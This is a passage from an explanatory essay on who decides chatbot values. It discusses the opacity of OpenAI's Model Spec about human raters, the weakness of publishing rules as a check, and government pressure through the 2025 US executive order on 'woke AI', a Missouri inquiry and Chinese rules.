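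OpenAI's Model Spec still leaves some of the process hidden. The company calls it "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, not how training produces it. OpenAI also says that its current models don't fully follow the Spec. The Spec omits who the raters were and what they were told, so if their habits influence a chatbot's manner, as the evidence suggests, readers won't learn about that influence from it.

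Publishing the Model Spec does not show that OpenAI is entitled to set the rules. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution and argues that publishing the rules constrains change, because the company has to make any change openly. This does constrain OpenAI, but only weakly, because it can rewrite the Spec whenever its own staff approve. A national constitution normally limits the people in power and makes it hard for them to change those limits alone.

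A defender might answer that newspapers and encyclopedias also choose their editorial standards without a vote, and that readers who dislike them can go elsewhere. This is reasonable for tone and many other product decisions. It is less convincing for politics, because there are only a few leading chatbots and, according to surveys, many of them lean the same way. A person who rejects one company's idea of balance may not find a very different one by switching.

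Critics who objected only that the words "human feedback" hide the developer's authority should be largely satisfied with the published rules, though not with the silence about raters. The rules make it clearer that the developer refused to share that authority with the public, but this doesn't meet the objection of critics who wanted it shared.

### Pressure from governments

Governments have also tried to influence the values of AI models. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that can distort a model's answers. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to include these principles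 in their contracts.

The order covers only what the government buys, but training and maintaining separate models is expensive, so a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to change the model everyone uses. The order allows ideological judgments that a user asks for or can readily see, and it lets companies show compliance by disclosing material such as specifications and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Publishing a specification can therefore help a company win federal contracts as well as public trust.

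Pressure can also come from an investigation. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. China goes much further, with 2023 rules that require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

An elected government has a kind of authority that no AI company has, because voters chose it and can remove it. But it also has a stake in many of the questions people ask chatbots. Trump still disputes the result of the 2020 election, and agencies under his control decide whether a model they buy is "truth-seeking". The raters in Coyne's authority role could at least be independent of both the company and the government.

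OpenAI's published rules allow for some government influence. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI promised that adapting ChatGPT to a particular place would never override its more important principles, except to comply with the law. It also promised to be open about significant changes of this kind. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision left both promises unchanged. They would matter most if a country required a chatbot to give a particular political answer. They offer less protection against informal pressure, because a company that wanted to please a government could change its raters' guidelines, and the public would know only that the new model had learned from human feedback.
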